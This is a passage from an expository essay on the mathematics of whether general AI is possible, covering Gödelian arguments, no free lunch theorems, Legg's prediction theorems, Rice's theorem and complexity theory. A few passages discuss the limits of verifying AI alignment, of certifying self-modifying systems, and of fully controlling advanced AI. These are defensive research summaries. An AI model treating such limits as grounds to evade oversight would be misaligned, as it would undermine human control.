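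Penrose answers Chalmers by limiting the argument to statements that a particular computation never ends. "I will never accept this sentence" isn't such a statement, so the paradox doesn't arise. He describes a being that accepts every true statement that a computation never ends, and no false ones, and says this being could consistently believe in its own soundness. But because the being is always right by definition, its existence would show only that complete self-trust can be consistent, and mathematicians would still need good grounds for trusting themselves completely.

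Other objections are more technical. Feferman found several errors in Penrose's logic. For example, Penrose had written that a consistent system always stays consistent when its Gödel sentence is added. One counterexample is Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". The axiom is false, but the resulting system is consistent, because Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency and so can't refute the axiom. The Gödel sentence of this new system implies that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which contradicts the axiom, so adding it makes the system inconsistent. Penrose accepted Feferman's corrections, and Feferman didn't think the errors were enough to defeat the argument. Feferman also considered a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but said that Penrose's argument did not strengthen that conviction.

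In *Why Gödel's Theorem Cannot Refute Computationalism* (1998), Geoffrey LaForte, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that Penrose's case depends on switching between precise and imprecise senses of its key terms. In a two-part study, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized* (2018), the philosopher Peter Koellner wrote out the new argument using formal rules for truth and provability and concluded that it fails.

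Penrose also concludes that if human understanding isn't computable, the brain must rely on some physical process that no computer can simulate. He looks for this process in quantum effects inside tiny structures called microtubules. A later section discusses whether a computer could simulate a brain.

### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel himself drew a more cautious conclusion in a lecture to the American Mathematical Society on 26 December 1951. *The Ethics of Logic* notes that the lecture survived only in manuscript and was published in 1995. He argued that either the human mind, even within pure mathematics, "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are mathematical problems of a certain type that the mind can never solve, or both.

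The problems concern Diophantine equations, which are equations to be solved in whole numbers, such as $x^2-2y^2=1$. To see why one of the two must hold, suppose that some consistent machine outputs everything the mind could ever prove in arithmetic. The machine's Gödel sentence is then true, but the mind can't prove it. This sentence is equivalent to the statement that a particular Diophantine equation has no solutions. So if the mind is such a machine, there is a Diophantine equation for which it can never settle whether solutions exist.

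Lucas believes that Gödel rejected the idea of unsolvable problems, and so thought that the mind surpasses every machine. But Gödel didn't claim that his theorem proved this. As Penrose acknowledges, Gödel allowed that there might be a "theorem-proving machine" that equals human mathematical ability, and that people might even discover it by experiment without being able to prove it sound.

Penrose considers this very far-fetched. He asks how natural selection could have produced an algorithm that can handle advanced set theory, which our ancestors had no use for. He thinks natural selection favoured a general, non-computational capacity for understanding. The point about set theory is a good reason to doubt that evolution produced a specialised algorithm for it. But natural selection could equally have favoured a general capacity that is computational, and people could have applied it to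 mathematics much later.

### What the argument would rule out

Even if all these objections fail, Lucas and Penrose's argument would show only that no machine equals an idealised mathematician, who never dies, never runs out of paper and eventually corrects every mistake. No real person equals this mathematician either. David Boyer pointed out that a person says and writes only a finite amount in a lifetime, so a program could reproduce all of it afterwards, rather like Block's giant table of conversations. Lucas replies that what matters is what a living person *could* still do. That may be a reason to think minds differ from machines, but it doesn't identify any job that a machine can't do.

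Lucas admits as much. He thinks that people could build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, although no machine could simulate all of it, and he calls the question that the machine can't answer "niggling". Working scientists rarely need to settle such questions. According to Feferman, it appears that all the mathematics used in science can be formalised in a system whose consistency follows from that of Peano arithmetic. Even research mathematics seems within reach, since AI systems have already proved theorems that human experts had tried and failed to prove. So the argument would leave human-level AI possible.

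Lucas thinks the argument rules out a mind that is a Turing machine, but not an artificial mind of some other kind. He allows that a sufficiently complex artefact might stop being predictable from its parts and "begin to have a mind of its own", though he would then no longer call it a machine.

The argument still has supporters. In interviews in 2025, Penrose still held that Gödel's theorem shows that understanding is more than computation. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, uses the Gödelian argument, among many other points, to argue that today's kinds of neural network cannot become AGI at any size. But the paper also has an appendix against the Gödelian argument, so its case can hardly rest on that argument.

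Mir Faizal, Lawrence Krauss and two colleagues apply similar reasoning to the whole universe in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025). They treat a complete theory of physics as a formal system from which an algorithm would generate space and time. By Gödel's theorem, this system couldn't prove some truths, and they argue that only non-algorithmic understanding could reach these. Since every simulation runs an algorithm, they conclude that the universe can't be a simulation.

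This doesn't follow, because a program can simulate a process without being able to prove every truth about it. A laptop can run the six-state machine Antihydra one step at a time, even if nobody can prove whether it ever halts. To show that no algorithm could generate the universe, Faizal and colleagues would need evidence that some physical event depends on the answer to a question no algorithm can settle.

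## Theorems against a learner that succeeds at everything

The halting theorem does not rule out a program that succeeds at every computable task, but two theorems about learning prove that no program can learn from examples to succeed at all of these tasks. A general learner is therefore impossible if "general" means universal.

### The no free lunch theorem

Suppose each number from 0 to 7 has the label "yes" or "no". A learner sees five labels: 0 yes, 1 no, 2 yes, 3 no, 4 yes. It has to guess the labels of 5, 6 and 7. Most people would guess no, yes, no, because the even numbers seem to get a yes.

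There are $2^3=8$ ways to label the last three numbers. The guess "no, yes, no" does this well against them:

| Correct guesses | Number of labellings |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 |

If all eight labellings are equally likely, the average number of correct guesses is

$$\frac{1\cdot3+3\cdot2+3\cdot1+1\cdot0}{8}=1.5,$$

or 50%. A learner that expects the pattern to reverse, and guesses yes, no, yes, also averages 50%. So does every other learner, because whatever it guesses for a number, four of the eight labellings agree.

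The no free lunch theorem generalises this example. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, state it for any finite set of inputs and labels. If all ways of labelling the inputs are equally likely, then every algorithm, whatever examples it has seen, gets an average share of

$$\frac{|Y|-1}{|Y|}$$

of the unseen inputs wrong, where $|Y|$ is the number of different labels. That is a half for two labels and nine tenths for ten, the same as for random guessing. A learner that beats chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others.

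Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, describe a second version, which makes no assumption about how likely each problem is. For every learner, there is a task that it will probably do badly and that some other learner does perfectly. This is enough to prove that no learner succeeds at everything, but it doesn't show that the tasks a given learner fails matter to anyone.

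The first version depends heavily on the premise that all labellings are equally likely, though people often cite it as proof that no general-purpose learning algorithm exists. Under that premise, each label is like a separate coin toss, so knowing five labels doesn't help us predict the next three. Lattimore and Hutter point out that under a similar assumption about the colour of the sky, green would be just as likely as blue tomorrow, even after a thousand years of blue skies.

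Even a small departure from the premise can make a difference. Suppose that before seeing any labels we think there is a 1% chance that even numbers get a yes and odd numbers a no, and a 99% chance that someone tossed a coin for each label. Coin tosses would produce the five labels above only once in 32 times. Having seen them, we should raise the probability of the even-odd rule to

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99/32}\approx0.24.$$

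A learner that follows the rule now gets about 62% of the remaining labels right on average, while one that predicts the opposite gets about 38%.

### A preference for simple patterns

Lattimore and Hutter replace the equal probabilities with probabilities that favour simple patterns. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the shortest-program length $K$ from Legg and Hutter's intelligence score. A string of a million 1s has a very short program, while a record of a million coin tosses would probably need a program about a million bits long.

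The probabilities come from Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It considers every program whose output fits the data so far and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. It then makes the prediction whose programs have the most total weight. This method learns to predict any sequence that a program can generate, but no computer can carry it out exactly, because no algorithm can compute the weights.

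Under these probabilities, some learner does better than chance. In Lattimore and Hutter's proof, the inputs are all the strings of $n$ bits, and the learner sees the labels of all but a fixed number of them. If every label it has seen is 1, it guesses 1 for the rest. This does better than chance because the probability of the rule "every label is 1" stays above some fixed positive number however large $n$ is. A rule with an exception among the unseen inputs becomes ever less likely as $n$ grows, since a program needs more bits to specify where the exception is. If the learner has seen a 0, it always guesses 0 or always guesses 1. At least one of these does no worse than chance on average, because whenever one is wrong the other is right.

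Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak" because it shows only that an advantage exists. They also note that some problems can be more likely than others without any learner having an advantage.

They then study a learner that picks the simplest rule consistent with its examples. It does well on highly structured problems, but only if the examples are varied enough. Suppose the inputs are the sixteen strings of four bits, and the correct label is the string's first bit. A learner that sees only the eight strings beginning with 0 will probably choose the rule "always 0" and mislabel the other eight. With examples chosen at random, it would very likely find the right rule. This learner isn't computable either, so practical programs can only approximate it.

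Goldblum and colleagues found good experimental evidence that real problems tend to have simple patterns. They used trained networks to compress the labels in real datasets, which would be almost impossible if the labels were random. They also turned rows of data on subjects such as airline delays into images, and networks designed to recognise pictures still generalised well on them. Language models favoured simple sequences of numbers, even before any training. One kind of learner can therefore do well on many different real tasks. Goldblum and colleagues point out that a single type of network, the transformer, now does jobs that used to need separate specialised programs.

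What counts as simple depends partly on the programming language. Changing the language changes a string's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for long strings but can matter a lot for short ones. The choice of language also affects Legg and Hutter's intelligence score, and according to *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), a suitable choice can make any program score as optimal.

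### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

A preference for simple patterns doesn't help against the second theorem, which assumes nothing about probabilities. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved it in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). The theorem holds even if the learner has unlimited time, memory and data.

The task is to predict an endless sequence of 0s and 1s that some program generates. A predictor $p$ is a program that takes the symbols so far and outputs a guess at the next one. It learns to predict the sequence $x_1x_2x_3\dots$ if there is some number $m$ such that

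$$p(x_1x_2\dots x_n)=x_{n+1}\quad\text{for all }n\ge m.$$

The learner may make mistakes at first, but from some point on it is always right, even if nobody knows when that point comes.

It is easy to design a predictor that learns any one computable sequence, since the predictor can contain the program that generates it. A simple predictor can also learn some very complicated sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that ends in an endless run of 0s, even if a million random symbols come first.

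But no predictor learns them all. Given any predictor $p$, Legg constructs a sequence by always choosing the opposite of its guess:

$$x_{n+1}=1-p(x_1x_2\dots x_n).$$

A program can generate a sequence by running the predictor $p$ and reversing each guess, so $p$ gets every symbol wrong. A universal predictor would have to learn this sequence because a program can generate it.

Take a predictor that guesses whichever symbol has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie:

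| Sequence so far | Guess | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence is 101010 and so on forever. The pattern is simple, but this predictor is wrong about every digit. A better predictor would predict the alternation correctly, but another sequence would contradict its every prediction, just as every patched halting checker has its own program $D$.

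A predictor that guesses randomly has the same problem. Another program can estimate how likely the predictor is to guess 0 or 1 and output the less likely symbol each time. The predictor is then right at most about half the time.

A universal Turing machine can generate any of these sequences if somebody gives it the right program. Legg's result is about a learner, which has only the symbols and must work out the rule from them.

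### Learning every sequence up to a given complexity

Legg also proved that, for every $n$, some predictor only slightly longer than $n$ bits learns all sequences of complexity at most $n$ bits.

This predictor has a number $h$ built in, which is how many programs of at most $n$ bits go on producing output forever. To predict the next symbol after $k$ symbols, it does the following:

1. Run all programs of at most $n$ bits in parallel, until $h$ of them have each produced $k+1$ symbols.
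2. Find one of these whose first $k$ symbols match the sequence so far.
3. Use its next symbol as the prediction.

Programs that eventually stop producing output may interfere at first, but once $k$ is large enough, only the $h$ programs with endless output reach $k$ symbols. These produce finitely many different sequences, so after enough symbols only the correct sequence still matches.

There are fewer than $2^{n+1}$ programs of at most $n$ bits, so $h$ fits into $n+1$ bits. For $n=1{,}000$, the predictor needs about 1,001 bits for $h$, another 20 or so to mark where $h$ ends, and a fixed number of bits for the rest of the program.

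The proof shows that a suitable predictor exists for each $n$, but not how to find one. No algorithm can compute $h$ for every $n$, because such an algorithm would let us build the universal predictor that Legg ruled out. Even with the right $h$, the predictor for $n=1{,}000$ would have to run about $2^{1001}$ programs, so it would be useless in practice.

Nothing much shorter will do. Reversing a predictor's guesses takes a fixed number of extra bits, say $c$, so the complexity of its opposite sequence is at most $c$ bits more than its own. A predictor of 900 bits fails on a sequence of complexity at most $900+c$. If that is no more than 1,000, the predictor has missed a sequence of complexity 1,000 or less. So a predictor that learns all of those must have more than $1{,}000-c$ bits. In general,

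$$K(p)>n-c$$

for any predictor $p$ that learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$.

Legg concludes that only very complex algorithms can be truly powerful predictors, which counts against the hope of writing a general learner in a few lines. This complexity also makes powerful predictors hard to analyse, as a further result of Legg's about unprovability confirms. But the theorem sets no upper limit on how much a predictor can learn as its length increases.

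### Would the same argument apply to people?

The no free lunch theorem applies to any method of guessing from examples, including a person's. If all eight labellings are equally likely, a person also averages 50% correct.

Legg's theorem applies to people if a computer could simulate their guesses. Someone who agrees with Penrose that no computer could do this can deny that the theorem applies. But a universal human learner would still have to learn every sequence that a program can generate, and people don't have enough time and memory to do that. For example, short programs generate the random-looking digits that protect bank transactions, and nobody can predict these digits by studying earlier ones.

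A useful test of any argument against general AI is therefore to replace "machine" with "person". If the argument still works, it doesn't rule out human-level AI, because people are at human level by definition. If it fails, it must rely on a premise that is true of machines but not of people, and that premise needs its own evidence. Lucas's premise about Gödel sentences is an example.

Schlereth (2025) claims to prove that algorithms face an "infinite choice barrier" when they must choose among infinitely many options. The proof combines results from three fields, none of which is only about machines.

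The first argument uses Rice's theorem, under which nearly every question about what programs do is undecidable. Schlereth infers that a system can't determine from within whether its frame, roughly the concepts and rules it works with, is adequate. But a program could have an adequate frame, or switch to a better one, without being able to prove it. Similarly, it is easy to write a program that prints only zeros, even though no algorithm can decide for every program whether it does. People don't have a general method for checking their concepts either. Physicists relied on Newton's idea of absolute time for about two centuries before Einstein replaced it.

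The second argument is that entropy becomes infinite when the options have a "heavy-tailed" distribution with $\alpha\le1$, which makes inference from probabilities unstable. Usually $\alpha$ measures how quickly extreme outcomes become rare, so that the chance of a result above $x$ falls roughly in line with $x^{-\alpha}$. On that reading the claim is wrong. Suppose that each whole number $n$ from 1 upwards has probability

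$$p_n=\frac{6}{\pi^2n^2}.$$

Here $\alpha=1$ and the average outcome is infinite, but the entropy is only about 2.4 bits, slightly more than for a fair choice among five options. The entropy of such a distribution is finite for every $\alpha$ above zero. If $\alpha$ is instead the exponent in the probabilities themselves, then with $\alpha\le1$ they add up to infinity, so they aren't probabilities. Some other distributions have infinite entropy, but a person choosing from one would face the same uncertainty as a machine.

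The third argument draws on a theorem of Gregory Chaitin's. Every formal system has a limit, and it cannot prove that any particular string is more complex than that limit. Schlereth infers that no algorithm can recognise an insight that goes beyond its frame. But scientists can recognise a good theory by comparing its predictions with measurements, without proving how complex the theory is. Astronomers tested Einstein's theory of gravity this way in 1919, when they measured how the Sun bent starlight. A program can also compare predictions with measurements.

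Schlereth has since published a version of the proof in Coq, but Coq can't check whether the proof's definitions and assumptions describe real machines or whether people are exempt from them.

In *On the Computability of Artificial General Intelligence*, Mappouras and Rossides (2025) claim that no algorithm can show capabilities that weren't already in it, and so none can be truly creative. The claim depends on what "already in it" means. If a program that teaches itself chess had the skill in it from the start, then arguably a baby who grows up to be a grandmaster did too.

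### LeCun's objection to the word "general"

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who used to lead AI research at Meta, accepts that people would fail the test too, and concludes that the word "general" is a mistake. The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* (2025) that he said on a podcast in December 2025, "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He thinks people only seem general to themselves, and that they play chess badly because they don't have enough memory to explore many sequences of moves.

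In a 2026 paper, Goldfeder, LeCun and two colleagues argue that AI should specialise. They use the no free lunch theorem against definitions of AGI that cover every computable task. They also argue that a system dividing finite energy among infinitely many tasks can put almost none into each, so a specialist will beat it.

This argument assumes that each task needs its own share. But one method can cover infinitely many tasks, as long multiplication does for every pair of whole numbers, and Goldblum and colleagues' experiments suggest that quite different real tasks have a lot in common. Goldfeder and colleagues make a stronger argument when they say that a specialist can often beat a generalist with the same resources. Their example is AlphaFold, which was built specifically to predict the shapes of proteins. However, a human-level machine only has to match people, who can't predict protein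 shapes as well as AlphaFold either.

Hassabis objected that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, and he said the same of today's large AI models. He accepted, though, that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. He also thought it more remarkable that people invented chess than that they play it imperfectly.

Taken literally, Hassabis's claim about learning conflicts with Legg's theorem that every program fails to learn some computable sequence, even with unlimited time, memory and data. Hassabis's claim is true if the data can include instructions, because a universal machine can follow any program it is given. Legg evidently doesn't think his theorem rules out AGI. In December 2025 he said that a "minimal AGI", able to do many of the cognitive tasks people do, could arrive as early as 2028.

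In a talk that Columbia Engineering reported, LeCun too thought that machines could reach human-level intelligence, though he said "I hate that term" about AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", for a system that can learn to outdo people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks that they can't. Such a system wouldn't have to master all of these tasks at once, but in other ways the goal is a higher standard than human-level AI.

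## Whether a proof can settle what a program is able to do

The theorems about learning do not settle whether human-level AI is possible. Even if someone built it, we might be unable to prove that it met the standard. We may also be unable to prove that nobody can build it, if that is true.

### Rice's theorem

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved what is now called Rice's theorem: for any non-trivial property of what programs do, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. It is a property of what programs do if any two programs that always give the same outputs either both have it or both lack it. "Outputs the square of every number it receives" is such a property, but "is less than 100 lines long" is not.

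The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. Suppose that a program $S$ can always tell whether another program squares numbers. To find out whether a program $a$ halts on an input $i$, write a new program $t$ that does the following with any number $n$:

1. Run $a$ on $i$ and ignore the result.
2. Output $n^2$.

If $a$ halts on $i$, then $t$ squares every number. If $a$ runs forever, $t$ never reaches the second step, so it outputs nothing. So $t$ is a squaring program exactly when $a$ halts on $i$. We could then find out whether $a$ halts on $i$ by giving the text of $t$ to $S$, without running $t$. That would solve the halting problem, so $S$ can't exist.

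The same proof works for other properties. In step 2, we use a program with the property, so that $t$ behaves like that program if $a$ halts and outputs nothing if $a$ doesn't halt. If a program that never outputs anything has the property, we instead use a program that lacks it and reverse the answers.

### Certifying AGI

*The Relativity of AGI* applies Rice's theorem to its own definition, which makes AGI relative to a family of tasks, a distribution, a scoring rule and a budget. An agent has to meet nine requirements. The first is breadth:

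$$\Pr_{\tau\sim\mu}\big(\Pi(\tau,A;B)\ge\theta\big)\ge1-\delta.$$

This means that the agent $A$, working within the budget $B$, has a probability of at least $1-\delta$ of scoring at least $\theta$ on a task $\tau$ drawn at random from the distribution $\mu$. With $\theta=0.8$ and $\delta=0.05$, it must score 80% or more on at least 95% of tasks, counting common tasks more heavily. Other requirements include learning new tasks quickly, combining skills, using tools and accurately judging its own chance of success.

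All nine requirements are about behaviour, and the paper assumes that some agents meet them and others don't. It concludes from Rice's theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every agent, whether that agent is an AGI. It also concludes that an AI system can't certify its own generality, and that any self-improvement plan that depends on such certificates is "ill-posed".

The budget causes a problem for this argument. Rice's theorem covers all programs, and the proof needs the ones that run forever. With a time limit, $t$ runs out of time whenever $a$ takes too long. Whether $t$ passes then depends on whether $a$ halts within the limit, which we can find out by running $a$ for that long. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, points out that two programs can give the same outputs but take different amounts of time, so a property that includes a time limit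 isn't purely about outputs. Rice's theorem alone therefore can't show that such a property is undecidable.

For breadth, an algorithm can come close to a complete answer. Suppose a computer can run and score each task within a fixed time. If there are finitely many tasks, it can test the agent on all of them. If there are infinitely many, it can test the agent on enough of the most common ones to cover 99.9% of the distribution, which gives the pass rate to within a tenth of a percentage point. That is enough to tell whether the agent meets the required threshold unless its pass rate is very close to it, in which case the computer can test more tasks. This could take far too long in practice, which would make the problem intractable rather than undecidable.

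### From every program to one program

Even where Rice's theorem applies, it rules out only a method that works for every program. Fox stresses that the theorem doesn't stop anyone from settling the question for a particular program. For example, it is easy to prove that a program consisting of the instruction "output $n\times n$" squares numbers.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) draws the same distinction for alignment, or whether an AI system does what people intend. The paper uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can check alignment for every system, but it also describes how to build systems that come with a proof of alignment. In one design, a second program checks each answer against a formal rule and replaces any answer that breaks the rule with a default that obeys it. If both programs always finish, the output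 always obeys the rule.

This design is good for guaranteeing that a system won't do something, because "I can't help with that" is usually a safe default. It is less useful for guaranteeing ability, since no default answer is correct for every question. Melo and colleagues also point out that one can verify a neural network with a fixed input size by trying every input, but this quickly becomes intractable. Even a black-and-white 28-by-28-pixel image has $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$, possible versions.

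Gumbau Mezquita extends Rice's theorem to AI systems that rewrite their own programs. For some ways of rewriting, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next rewrite will preserve a safety property. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a lasting certificate is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. This doesn't follow, because a system could answer every question with 1 in its first version, 2 in its second, and so on. It would never stop changing, yet we can easily prove that every version will always give an answer. A more useful system could make a change only when it had a proof that the change was safe. It would have to reject some safe changes because it couldn't find a proof, but it wouldn't need to decide every case.

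Rice's theorem implies that if a formal system proves only true statements, there are some programs for which it can prove neither that the program squares numbers nor that it doesn't. If the system had a proof one way or the other for every program, an algorithm could go through all the proofs in order until it found the one about a given program. The algorithm would then decide whether any program squares numbers, which is impossible by Rice's theorem. The theorem doesn't identify the programs that have no proof either way, and the programs that engineers want to check may not be among them.

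### Powerful predictors without proofs

As the previous section explained, for every $n$ some predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to $n$ bits, and any such predictor must itself have a complexity of more than $n-c$ bits, where $c$ is a fixed number. Legg also proved that for any given formal system, if $n is above some threshold, the system can't prove that any particular predictor learns all those sequences, even though infinitely many predictors do.

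The proof supposes that the system proves only true statements, and goes as follows:

1. Write a search program that goes through all the system's proofs. It stops when it finds a proof that some predictor $p$ learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$, and then outputs $p$.
2. The search program can be short. It has to contain the system's axioms and rules, which stay the same for every $n$, and the number $n$ itself, which takes roughly $\log_2 n$ bits.
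3. If the search succeeds, the complexity of $p$ is no greater than the length of the search program, because that program outputs $p$.
4. But $p$ must have a complexity of more than $n-c$. For large $n$ this is more than the length of the search program, so the search can't succeed and there is no such proof.

Suppose the axioms, rules and search instructions take 600 bits, and $c$ is 100. For $n=1{,}000$, the search program needs about 20 more bits to specify $n$. Any predictor it found would have a complexity of at most 620 bits, but a predictor that learns all these sequences needs more than 900. Legg estimates that the threshold would be around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language.

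Adding axioms can raise the threshold. Legg's own predictor contains a number $h$, the count of programs of at most $n$ bits that produce endless output. If we add the correct value of $h$ as an axiom, the system can prove that the predictor works. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the new axiom is about $n$ bits long, so the search program is no longer short. But no algorithm can compute $h$ for every $n$, so we have no general way to find the right axiom.

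Legg concludes that people can't discover extremely powerful predictors mathematically, and that developing very general ones must at some point become mainly experimental. But a predictor can work without a proof that it does, and engineers already develop language models largely by training them and testing the results. Human-level AI also doesn't have to be that powerful, and the theorem doesn't settle whether someone could prove that a program meets a lower standard.

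### "Some program passes" and "no program passes"

How hard a claim is to prove also depends on its logical form. Take a test that a computer can run and mark in a limited time, and write $T(p)$ for "program $p$ passes". The two opposing claims are

$$\exists p\,T(p)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\forall p\,\neg T(p),$$

or "some program passes" and "no program passes".

If some program passes the test, we can always prove it by writing the program down, running the test and checking the result, though finding the program may be very hard. The claim that no program passes covers infinitely many programs, so we can't prove it by testing them one at a time. We need a general argument, and a given formal system may not contain one even if the claim is true. Gödel's sentence has the same form, since it amounts to "no number encodes a proof of this sentence".

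Random data provide another example. If we toss a coin a million times and record the results as bits, it is very likely that no program of at most 999,990 bits prints this record since, as with compression, fewer than one record in 500 has such a short description. But the formal systems mathematicians normally use can't prove this, because a million bits is far above the limit that Chaitin's theorem sets for them. We can't settle it by running all the programs either, because some will run forever. There could likewise be good evidence that AGI is impossible, but no proof.

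It would also be strange to prove that such a question has no answer within a formal system. If a program passed the test, a record of its run would give a proof of this in the system. So if we knew that the system had no proof that any program passes, we would know that no program does.

If a fixed test has finitely many possible conversations and the program can be any size, a giant lookup table can pass it. The question is more interesting if we limit both the program's length and its running time. An exhaustive search of the finitely many cases would then prove either that some program passes or that none does. But there are $2^{1000}$ programs of exactly 1,000 bits, and testing a billion billion of them every second would take about $10^{275}$ years. A large language model is vastly longer than 1,000 bits. A cleverer argument might avoid most of the search, as it did for sudoku and the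 five-state machines, but nobody has a general way of finding one.

The asymmetry depends on having a test that a computer can mark. "Learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$" isn't such a test, because no finite number of correct predictions shows that a predictor will never make another mistake. Legg could prove that some predictor meets this condition, but above the threshold nobody can prove within the given system that any particular predictor does.

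If the test is as vague as "thinks as well as an educated adult", neither claim is mathematical yet. Even after someone makes the test exact, people can disagree about whether passing it would amount to AGI, as they do about existing tests.

### Impossibility results about AI

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list more than forty results and conjectures about what AI systems, or the people who build them, can't do. They sort them into five categories by what causes the impossibility:

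| Category | Source of the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Formal reasoning can't settle every question. | Rice's theorem |
| Indistinguishability | Different causes produce the same observations. | Behaviour alone doesn't reveal whether an odd choice reflects odd preferences or bad planning. |
| Induction | Limited experience fits many different rules. | the no free lunch theorem |
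| Trade-offs | Several desirable properties conflict. | Arrow's theorem, that no way of combining voters' rankings meets every condition on a short list of reasonable ones |
| Intractability | A solution would take too many resources. | Some functions that a deep neural network computes efficiently would need an enormous network with fewer layers. |

None of these results shows that AGI is impossible. In fact, the survey assumes that intelligent behaviour that can achieve its goals is computable. The results limit more specific things, such as predicting exactly what an AI system will do, or explaining its decisions in a way that is both fully accurate and easy to understand. Brcic and Yampolskiy mark several of them as unproved or dependent on strong assumptions. They also point out that one proof that people can't fully control an advanced AI system would also show that people can't fully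 control each other, or even themselves.

Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that nobody can guarantee safety with complete certainty, but that probabilistic guarantees are possible. Rice's theorem doesn't justify the first claim, since designs like Melo and colleagues' can come with a proof. Their better reason is that a proof about a program applies to a physical machine only if the assumptions about the hardware and its surroundings are true, and nobody can establish those by mathematics alone.

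A more recent theorem concerns hallucination, which is when a language model makes something up and presents it as fact. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, treats a model as a collection of components that each hold some knowledge and compete to influence the answer. Ideally, the process would have four properties:

- the components report their knowledge truthfully;
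- the answer expresses no more confidence than they supplied;
- every component with relevant knowledge contributes;
- the answer is the best that the available knowledge allows.

Suppose someone asks a model how trade talks ended, and it has information that they took place but not about the result. It could invent an agreement, which would be untruthful. It could refuse to answer, which would waste the information it has. Or it could answer that the talks took place but that it has no information about the result, which is honest but may disappoint the user.

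Karpowicz proves that no process can have all four properties when the components compete over a fact they all hold. The proof uses the Green–Laffont theorem from economics, which is about getting people to report private information truthfully. A second version covers components that give probabilities. Suppose two components assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct next word, and the model averages these to 0.5. If the penalty for giving that word a probability of $p$ is $-\log_2 p$ bits, the components' penalties average about 1.74 bits, but the combined forecast's penalty is 1 bit. Karpowicz counts this kind of difference as confidence that the components didn't supply. The difference is zero if the components give the word the same probability.

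Karpowicz says that the theorem doesn't prove that language models are bound to make false statements, although the name "impossibility of hallucination control" suggests it. The extra confidence can accompany a correct answer. In a third version, about the transformer networks inside language models, the measured excess depends on how one divides the network into components, even though the output stays the same. Karpowicz sees the result as a guide to choosing which property to sacrifice. For example, a medical system might favour truthfulness and a writing tool imagination.

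## The claim that learning human behaviour is intractable

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that a program could behave like a person, but argue that finding such a program by learning from examples is intractable. Their proof uses complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems.

### Polynomial time and NP-hardness

Suppose a host has to decide which of 100 people to invite to a party. The guest list must meet many conditions, each about three people, such as "invite Ann or Bob, or leave out Carol". The host could check every possible list to see whether any meets all the conditions, but there are $2^{100}$ lists, far too many to check.

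Checking a single list is much easier, because the host only has to go through the conditions once. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. For $n=100$, $n^3$ is only a million. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. The class NP contains those where every "yes" has evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The party problem is in NP, since a suitable guest list is such evidence.

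A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved in the early 1970s that problems like the host's are NP-hard. So if P and NP are different, no polynomial-time algorithm solves the party problem in every case. Most computer scientists believe they are different, but the question was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine.

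The party problem becomes easy if every condition mentions only two people. It can then be solved by a randomised algorithm, which makes some of its choices by tossing a coin. The algorithm starts with any guest list. As long as some condition isn't met, it picks one such condition, tosses a coin to choose one of its two people, and changes whether that person is invited. If a suitable list exists, finding one takes at most $n^2$ changes on average for $n$ people, or 10,000 for 100 people. For 100 people, the chance of not having found one after 200,000 changes is less than one in a thousand. So a problem can be NP-hard as a whole even when a large group of its cases is easy.

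### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI and works under ideal conditions. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any existing or future learning method.

Each situation is a string $s$ of $n$ bits, and each behaviour is a string $b$ of some fixed number of bits. Ingenia can draw as many pairs $(s,b)$ as she has time for from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which represents what people do in different situations. $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ is the set of those that people might show in situation $s$. She has to find a program of at most $K$ bits for an algorithm $A$ that satisfies

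$$\Pr_{s\sim\mathcal{D}_n}\big[A(s)\in B_s\big]\ \ge\ \frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\epsilon(n).$$

The left side is the probability that $A$ does something a person might do in a randomly chosen situation. The fraction $|B_s|/|B|$ is how often a randomly chosen behaviour would succeed, which the paper assumes is the same in every situation. Ingenia's method has to find such a program with probability at least $\delta(n)$.

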